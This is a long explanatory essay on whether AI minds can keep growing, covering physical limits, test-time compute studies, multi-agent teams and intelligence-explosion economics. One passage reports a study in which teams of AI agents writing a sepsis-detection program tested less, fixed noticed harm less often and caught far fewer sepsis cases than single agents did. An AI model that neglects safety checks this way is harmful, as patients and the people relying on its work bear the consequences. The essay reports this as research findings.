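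Pumping coolant through the machine helps a lot, but the pipes take up space and push the computing parts further apart. In a very large ball, the share of the volume left for computing is inversely proportional to the radius. Running more slowly also helps, because some circuits waste far less energy when they change state gradually, down to the minimum that Landauer's principle sets for erasing information. In one of Sandberg's examples, slowing the circuits to about 3% of full speed cuts their heat a thousandfold. A ball with a radius of a kilometre could then be 86% computing material, compared with less than 1% at full speed. Both heat and the speed of light therefore make large machines more practical if they run slowly.

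### Wiring

Connections may take up even more space than cooling. If a machine grows while each part keeps the same number of long-distance links, the number of links rises with the cube of the radius and their average length rises with the radius. Their total volume therefore rises with the fourth power of the radius, so wiring takes up a growing share of the machine.

Sandberg works this out for Zeus, an imaginary computer with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Each of its processing nodes is 0.3 millimetres wide and has about 100 links to other nodes, only one of them long. Every link joins two nodes, so there is half a long link per node. A long link is about 12,000 kilometres of fibre, and half of one takes up 60 cubic millimetres, compared with 0.027 for a node. Links therefore fill about 2,200 times as much space as nodes, or more than 99.9% of the computer.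 All the processing happens in an outer shell 1,350 metres thick.

With the same nodes and the same number of links per node, a ball about 4 kilometres in radius would already be half wiring. Designers could reduce that share by using fewer long links, but messages would then have to pass through more intermediate nodes.

### Brains have the same problems

Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that as brains get larger from species to species, white matter, the brain's long fibres, grows faster than the grey matter that does most of the computing. Communication uses four-fifths of the human cortex's energy. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

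Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses and raises signal speed by only about 40%. Thinner fibres would save space, but below about 150 to 200 nanometres they become too noisy, because a single membrane channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. Some fibres in the cortex are already close to this limit.

Brains have evolved ways to put off these problems. Most primate neurons stay small even in larger brains, so a human brain fits 86 billion of them into 1.4 kilograms. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin expects larger brains to meet diminishing returns rather than a hard limit. Machines could avoid some constraints, especially slow signals and noisy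 membranes, but not the geometry that makes wiring grow faster than volume.

### Can a divided machine still be one mind?

A large machine can do much the same as a large brain. Sandberg suggests a hierarchy in which small parts stay closely synchronised internally, exchange results with their neighbours less often, and contribute to decisions of the whole even less often. People already work somewhat like this. Fast, low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when needed. The conscious mind takes hundreds of milliseconds to act as a whole, yet it experiences itself as a unit. Sandberg conjectures that adding levels would allow much larger minds that stay unified at the top.

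Whether the result is one mind depends on the timescale. If the planet-sized computer consists of human-like parts that run a million times faster than people, a message from the far side takes 0.04 seconds, in which each part does as much thinking as a person does in 11 hours. On that timescale, the parts are like colleagues who correspond by overnight post, so by the working definition they are many minds. But the planet as a whole could still combine their results every few seconds and pursue a plan of its own. On the scale of seconds, it would be a single, rather slow mind.

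Dividing a mind makes some thoughts slower. In Towell's example of a pattern spread over 500 variables, a part that held all 500 could search for it at full speed. If the variables were scattered across the planet, the search would have to wait for signals at every step that combined them. A hierarchy therefore works best when most of the work is local and the parts can pass on short summaries. When they can't, adding parts makes the machine larger but may not make it think better.

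### How much does longer thinking help today's models?

A language model can attend to only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. This maximum, called its context window, is the nearest thing it has to a working memory. Developers can give a model more test-time compute, which is the computing power it uses while working on a problem, for instance by having it reason for longer.

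McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how far this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave up to 12 leading models budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget evaluators typically use. The last column converts the gain into a rate, because some budgets rose much more than others.

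| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
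| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain in points on TerminalBench is weak evidence of levelling off, because its budget rose by little more than a third and all six models were still improving at the end. All ten models were also still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of hacking exercises. Scores on HealthBench, by contrast, levelled off within its typical budget. The averages don't show the large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

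The point where performance levels off has moved as models have improved. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of their successors. Newer models improved mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. They also needed fewer tokens, but only on some benchmarks. Feedback increased the gains from repeated attempts, which added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't.

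Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, report a much earlier plateau. They made models keep working after the models had tried to stop. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved until its history reached 112,000 tokens, but did not improve significantly between there and 128,000. Regular summaries and advice from a stronger model raised scores on other tasks, but scores still flattened or fell as the runs continued. Li and colleagues conclude that the plateau is inherent in longer runs.

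The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that models often lost correct answers as their histories grew. The AI Security Institute gave credit if any answer submitted during a run was correct, so a model that found the solution and later abandoned it still passed. Its software also replaced old parts of the history with a summary at 130,000 tokens. The Institute's curves are better evidence of what models can find, while Li and colleagues' curves are better evidence of what a user would get.

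Other studies also find that the plateau comes at different points for different models and problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) observed models abandoning correct answers during long reasoning, but one 32-billion-parameter model kept benefiting for longer than another of the same size. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that extra computation stopped helping early on school-level mathematics and much later on competition problems. *GIM* (2026) found that raising the thinking budget from low to high improved several leading models by about as much as the gap between two different leading models. On spatial problems, though, the step from medium to high added less than a third as much as the step from low to medium.

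### Longer inputs and larger models

Context windows have grown to up to a million tokens in models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Beyond Context Length* (2026). But a model that can find one fact in a long text may still be unable to use the whole text at once.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Most of the leading models could recall a stated fact almost perfectly. They did much worse when they had to keep track of a changing situation, such as the positions of balls under cups that are repeatedly swapped, or the state of computer code after a series of edits. Some other tests asked them to learn a pattern, such as how a certain chess player tends to move. Performance on both kinds of task fell at long lengths, in some cases by 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, even though longer inputs contain more examples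 of a pattern and should make it easier to learn.

This is close to a direct test of whether a model can maintain a common picture. It is also a harsh test, because the instructions prohibited code for the tracking tasks, and a short program could follow the cups perfectly with very little memory.

Models also have trouble combining information in more ordinary work. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that the scores of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Scores fell most on questions that required combining several documents. Giving a model less text at a time can avoid some of this loss. But *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that the history of a long task keeps growing towards the limit of the context window unless something manages it.

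Developers can also make the model itself larger. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five related models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One task was to add up a list of numbers. Accuracy fell exponentially as the list got longer, and the length a model could typically manage rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied this length by about 1.6, so returns diminished but didn't plateau, at least over this range. The larger models didn't reliably use fewer tokens for the problems they solved.

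### Limits of design

These results come from current designs and training methods, not from the speed of light or any other physical limit on the size of a mind. For example, a model that can write and run an ordinary calculator program can already add far more than 364 numbers without error. Genewein and colleagues expect the processing speed and working memory of a single AI to keep growing with computing power, though perhaps with diminishing returns.

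Training can create a plateau. *Parcae* (2026) studies an experimental design in which models think longer by passing information through the same layers more times. The gains from extra passes level off near the average number used in training. A developer could therefore try to raise the plateau by training with more passes, although this takes more computing power.

A rough calculation suggests that physics leaves room for a single mind much larger than current models. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens a second and its parts have to exchange results 100 times for each token. Each exchange can then take up to a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can cross a ball 30 kilometres wide. Real networks are slower than light, and cooling and wiring would take up much of the space. But a ball that size could hold a city, while the models that lose track of the cups run on machines that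 fit inside a single building.

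## If single minds stop improving, can groups of them go on?

A limit on single minds need not limit what AI can achieve, because developers can run many AIs at once. Genewein and colleagues consider a future in which each AI levels off near human ability while effective compute keeps growing. Within a few years, millions of such AIs could divide up hard problems as people do in companies and research fields. The group might outperform any human organisation even if none of its members was a genius. In that case, more computing power would be enough to reach superintelligence, without another breakthrough in how to build a single mind. Genewein and colleagues leave open how many kinds of problem this would work for.

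### What groups of AIs have that human groups lack

A company that needs another good engineer has to find one or take years to train one, but a developer can train one AI specialist and copy it with everything it has learnt. The developer can run thousands of copies while there is work for them, then pause them without losing anything. The copies can also learn together. Training changes the numbers inside a model in small steps, so if the copies practise on different tasks, the developer can average the changes and apply the result to all of them, so that each copy benefits from the others' practice.

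Communication is also easier for groups of AIs. A human manager can talk to only a few people, so large organisations need several layers of management, and the managers at each layer pass on only part of what they hear. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee.

The number of AIs could also grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that it could rise about 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. The estimate is the product of two trends. Each year, the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. For example, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

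If the number of AIs grew 25-fold a year, a thousand would become a million in just over two years. But most of this growth comes from better software, and whatever stopped single minds from improving might also stop them from getting cheaper to run. If only the hardware growth continued, at 2.5-fold a year, reaching a million would take seven and a half years. The plateau would then delay a group of that size but not prevent it, as long as the supply of chips kept growing.

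To count as superintelligent in the strict sense, a million AIs would have to outdo tens of thousands of experts working for a decade. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work in that time, which a million AIs working at human speed would match in under four months. It is harder to say whether so many AIs could work usefully on one problem.

### Does human achievement come from individuals or from culture?

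One reason for optimism about groups is that people have always depended on them. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay drawing on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, argues that people outdo other apes mainly because they copy what others have worked out. Hardly anyone would think of counting to a hundred if nobody taught them. The Romans did arithmetic without a zero, though they were no less intelligent than the children who now learn to use one at school. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit built igloos and hunted the local animals.

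If knowledge accumulates when many people try things and copy whatever works, a large population of AIs could accumulate it too, even if none of them became smarter. Every AI could use a discovery as soon as one of them made it.

The essay itself draws a less optimistic conclusion. New knowledge comes from trying things in the world, most of which fail, so a shortage of data would hold back any AI, however intelligent. A large group could try more things at once, but it would still have to wait for the results.

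The essay also claims that people and chimpanzees hardly differ in individual intelligence, which seems too strong. It says that people are born with a drive to imitate and with brains adapted to absorbing culture, and these are differences between an individual person and an individual chimpanzee. Culture can greatly increase what a group can do, but only if its members can learn what the others have found.

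### Can numbers make up for quality?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the standard economic model of research, which adds everyone's effort into a single total. In that model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. But Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

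A simple calculation shows when numbers help. If each of N independent attempts at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A larger group helps most with problems just beyond a single member's reach. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing a solution, and ten thousand are almost certain to produce one. If one attempt in a billion succeeds, ten thousand attempts have only a 1 in 100,000 chance. These odds assume that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model may share a blind spot and all fail together. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.

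How much the objection matters depends on where single minds level off. A million copies of an AI stuck at the level of a first-year student might contribute little to AI research. But if the best AI reached Radford's level and then stopped improving, its developer could run a million copies of it. No human organisation has been able to do this, because outstanding researchers are rare and nobody can copy them.

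### Work that has to happen in order

Even a million outstanding researchers couldn't all work at once if each had to wait for another's result. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, sets the limit. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish the job faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 weeks, including five weeks of steps that each depend on the one before. With 95 workers, the other 95 weeks of work take one week, so the project takes six. With a million workers it still takes slightly more than five weeks, so no number of workers can make the project more than 20 times faster.

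| Workers | Speed-up if 50% is sequential | If 5% is sequential | If 1% is sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 100 |

Amdahl's law limits how soon a group can finish one job of a fixed size, but not how many jobs it can do, so a million AIs could work on thousands of such projects at the same time. Faster thinking can also shorten sequential steps, which extra workers can't do. If each AI thought ten times faster, the five weeks of sequential steps would take half a week, unless that time was spent waiting for something like a chemical reaction.

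Amdahl's formula is also too optimistic because it doesn't account for workers repeating one another's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes". Tadepalli models it by making the rate of progress proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress only ten times faster.

Duplication could be especially bad among copies of one model, because they tend to have the same ideas. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine AI agents that could together complete up to eight jobs if they chose well among the available options. Giving each agent a different number raised the average for one model, Sol, from 6.0 jobs to 7.25. When all nine agents received the same number, the average fell to 5.1. The agents chose the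 option labelled A about as often overall with shared numbers as with different ones, so the different numbers seem to have helped by spreading out the choices within each group. Different numbers didn't help every model, since agents running on Haiku always chose A.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result from a group of AIs so far is the solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. People had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another AI then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check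 every step.

In early September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem. Agents could communicate only within their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI also assigned some easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly 100 agents solved one of them, a version of the smoothness question for fluids without viscosity or any outside force. Its staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising Millennium problem, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the solution to the easier problem. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them on.

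The agents spent most of their time thinking separately. They wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes but sent only 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. If all 10,000 had run from start to finish, they would have worked for about 100 years in total, and each would have sent a message about every 20 minutes, too rarely for the group to count as a single mind.

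The work was cheap for a problem this famous. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

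The result shows that thousands of AIs can work productively on one deep problem for several days. It doesn't show that adding agents can make up for a lack of ability, because the agents ran on a new model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with an even better version partway through. To separate the effect of numbers from that of ability, researchers would have to give the same problem to a single agent with as many tokens, or to 10,000 copies of a weaker model.

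People also helped the agents by choosing the problems and deciding when to move agents between them. OpenAI had started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later connected the rumour with unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release. But the rumour may still have helped, because it suggested that such problems could now be solved.

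### When nobody looks after the whole

A group can also fail because each member does its own part and nobody checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

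These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams made choices that were much less safe than those of single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the detection program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

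Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about an emergency when others are present. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to fix the harm when they noticed it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the recommender. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code.

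The study measures a team's capability less than it measures which goal the team favours. But a large research project could fail in the same way if each part looked correct and the mistake appeared only when someone put the parts together.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a harder kind of cooperation, in which each agent worked for a different person but all the agents shared a resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for one model and from 82% to 25% for another.

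Fairly simple changes removed many of the failures. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader and told it to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, though teams of 16 still did worse. In another setting, agents placed shared orders or bookings before reading messages from the others. With a rule that made them read the messages first, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated. These agents had no common goal, so cooperation was probably harder for them than it would be for copies working on one research problem.

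### Which kinds of work divide well?

Teams of agents usually use more computing power than one agent, which can make them look better than they are. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same amount of computing power. They tested four ways of organising a team and up to nine models on six kinds of task. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with a single agent.

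| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 81% better | 57% better |
| Web research | 32% | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Office work | 63% | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 2% better | 19% worse |
| Software engineering | 52% | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | 39% worse | 70% worse |

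Teams did 0.3% worse on average, but the two extremes are more informative. To analyse a company, one agent can read the news while another studies its official filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their reports. To build a wall in the game, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall, and each step depends on the one before. Teams still divided up this work, and their members used up the budget on messages and on checking things that everyone could already see.

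Messages also lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. They tested this on questions that require several facts in a chain. With equal thinking budgets, a single agent did as well as or better than five kinds of team, except when the budget was too small for real reasoning. But the argument assumes that the single agent can use all the material it is given. Current models often can't do this with long documents, and a team whose members each read less could then catch up.

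Work therefore divides best when its parts depend little on one another, its results fit into short messages and its answers are easier to check than to find. Searching for security flaws in many programs is a good example. Much of mathematics also divides well, because once someone has proved an intermediate result, others can use it without repeating the reasoning. A long series of experiments divides badly if each design depends on the previous result. So does any problem that is hard because someone must see how hundreds of details fit together.

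Kim and colleagues' test was fair because it used equal budgets, but its teams had at most four agents. The collective argument concerns a single mind that has stopped gaining from extra computing power, so the only alternative to a group is to leave the extra chips unused. *WybeCoder* (2026), which studies AIs that write programs along with proofs that the programs work, offers a more relevant comparison. When agents worked in sequence, starting a second attempt became a better use of computing power than continuing the first after about 22 calls to the model. When a group of agents split the problem into smaller goals and shared their progress, that point came at around 1,200 calls, so the group could make good use of over 50 times as much computing power on one attempt. However, a proof checker could test each piece of the group's work, and most research problems don't allow that.

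## Does AI research get harder faster than AI researchers get better?

If large groups of AIs can do useful research, they can study AI itself. Each advance then makes the next round of researchers better or more numerous. But each discovery can be made only once, and the remaining ones are usually harder to make. Progress speeds up if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and otherwise slows down.

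Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

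One reply is that the chip industry took four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold, whereas the number of AI researchers could grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the number of AI researchers grew at the same rate, it would increase 18-fold in about 15 months.

This point about speed is fair, but it doesn't settle whether AI researchers will get better faster than their research gets harder. Much of the tenfold growth comes from better algorithms, which may also get harder to find.

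### Returns to research

Economists compare the two effects with a single number, the returns to research, which is how many times AI research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AIs write papers that reduce the computing power each AI needs, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

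Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months. If the one after that needs 18 papers, four AIs take four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress keeps slowing.

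If the doublings instead need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

If each doubling needs *f* times as much work as the last, returns to research, *r*, equal 1/log₂(*f*). So *r* is 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so *r* = 1 is the dividing line between slowing down and speeding up. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that returns stay constant.

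| Returns to research | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 100 days | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 25 days | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | 2.7 months |

Growth that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. With returns of 0.7, research capacity grows about 30-fold in the first ten months. Early growth also changes little near the dividing line. Returns of 1 and 1.07 eventually produce very different outcomes, but they reach a thousandfold increase only two months apart.

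Over roughly four decades of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore brought about five doublings in transistors. Davidson estimates this return at about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though these estimates may be somewhat too high. If every doubling in transistors had also doubled the number of chip designers, chip design would have accelerated enormously. The 18-fold increase shows that ideas got harder to find, but not that the difficulty rose faster than an automated workforce would have grown.

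### The case for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson start from the moment when AI can do every part of AI research. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that in 2025 the same chips could have run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025. As a rough guess, they think the extra AI researchers would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

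The number of copies could overstate how much they can get done. If the first AI to match human experts needs thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. That would delay the speed-up until the software needed less computation.

Eth and Davidson use estimates of past returns to judge whether progress would then keep accelerating. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated returns of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AIs learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical efficiency of algorithms rose 28% a year while the number of American programmers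 and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which implies returns of about 4.

They then adjust this estimate twice. Measures of training efficiency miss improvements that developers make after training, such as better prompting and tools, and much of the gain from AI becoming able to do new things. Correcting for each omission might double the estimate, so their best guess rises to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, and a fixed supply would make discoveries harder.

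The final range includes values above and below one, so the corresponding times in the table run from 85 years to 3.3 months. The two adjustments affect the result about as much as the data do, and both depend on judgement. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least decently likely if people don't prevent it, which seems about as strong a conclusion as these numbers can support. They also accept that returns must fall to zero as software nears the best that a given stock of chips can run. An explosion would stop accelerating before then, once returns fell below one.

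Training time may also slow progress. Eth and Davidson expect it to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one, because researchers can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For instance, if efficiency improved 30-fold, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time.

Ord also objects that when efficiency is what grows in models of this kind, the AIs become more numerous but no smarter, so the result is really a "labour explosion". Ord sees this as something like a lower bound, since AIs could also choose to work on making their successors more intelligent. That seems right about labour, but more labour may achieve little if something else is scarce.

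### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Computing power could be the bottleneck in AI research, because a researcher with a promising idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. If more ideas can't make up for too few experiments, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how AI companies spend their money. Their 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will shift heavily towards computing if it can easily replace people with experiments, but hardly shift if it needs the two in fixed proportions. The size of the shift gives the elasticity of substitution, where 1 is again the line between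 substitutes and complements.

With plain computing power as the input, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58, so one can easily substitute for the other. Whitfill and Wu then instead used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models, which they calculated by dividing its research computing power by the computing power used for training. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

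The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has changed the ratio of computing power to researchers a hundredfold, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the leading models also need 100 times as much computing power as before. A full-scale experiment now costs ten times more, and the company runs as many per researcher as it used to, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

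The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Cheaper computing lets researchers run more and more experiments if that size stays fixed, but not if it has to keep pace with the largest models.

We can't tell from the data which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power at every company. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the true share changed. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, since it falls to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when compute prices are calculated differently. And if plain computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result, but it changed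 it greatly.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 allows a software intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes further improvements so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion. They find this fairly implausible. In a forum comment, Whitfill adds that the elasticity might fall over time, so an explosion could begin and then fizzle.

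Eth and Davidson had anticipated the problem and suggested several ways round it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If they made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AI labour were abundant, AIs could check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also put more effort into prompting and tools, which need little computing power to test.

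The argument that experiments will need less computing power works only if small experiments are enough. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes computing power go further by the same factor for experiments and for the leading model, so the number of full-scale experiments doesn't change. Extrapolating from small experiments helps more, but in their model a fixed skill at extrapolating raises the pace of research without changing whether it explodes. To change that, AIs would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

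Evidence also suggests that many past discoveries depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli cites Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help large training runs more than small ones. Such gains might soon run out on a fixed stock of chips.

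Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also suggest that researchers may have found ideas that suit large scales because they expected more chips every year and had little reason to look for any other kind. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for other kinds of ideas, though nobody knows what they would find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that the length of any software-driven acceleration depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other, and that no good estimate of this exists.

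### More tasks and cheaper work

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, leaves out experiments and looks more closely at labour. It treats research as many tasks, such as writing code, reading results and choosing what to try next. Tadepalli calls the share of tasks that AI can do its capability, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on its share per unit of computing power. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

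If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited computing power multiplies research capacity by at most

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − 0.61))

With half the tasks automated, the limit is 2 to the power 2.56, or about 6. People move to the half that AI can't do, which doubles the effort on each of those tasks, and the unlimited supply of everything else roughly triples the value of that effort. With 90% automated, the limit is 10 to the power 2.56, or about 370.

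The table applies the full model to different amounts of AI labour. It compares research capacity with that of the human staff alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 9 AI researchers per person | 99 AI researchers per person | Unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 times | 5.5 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 68 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

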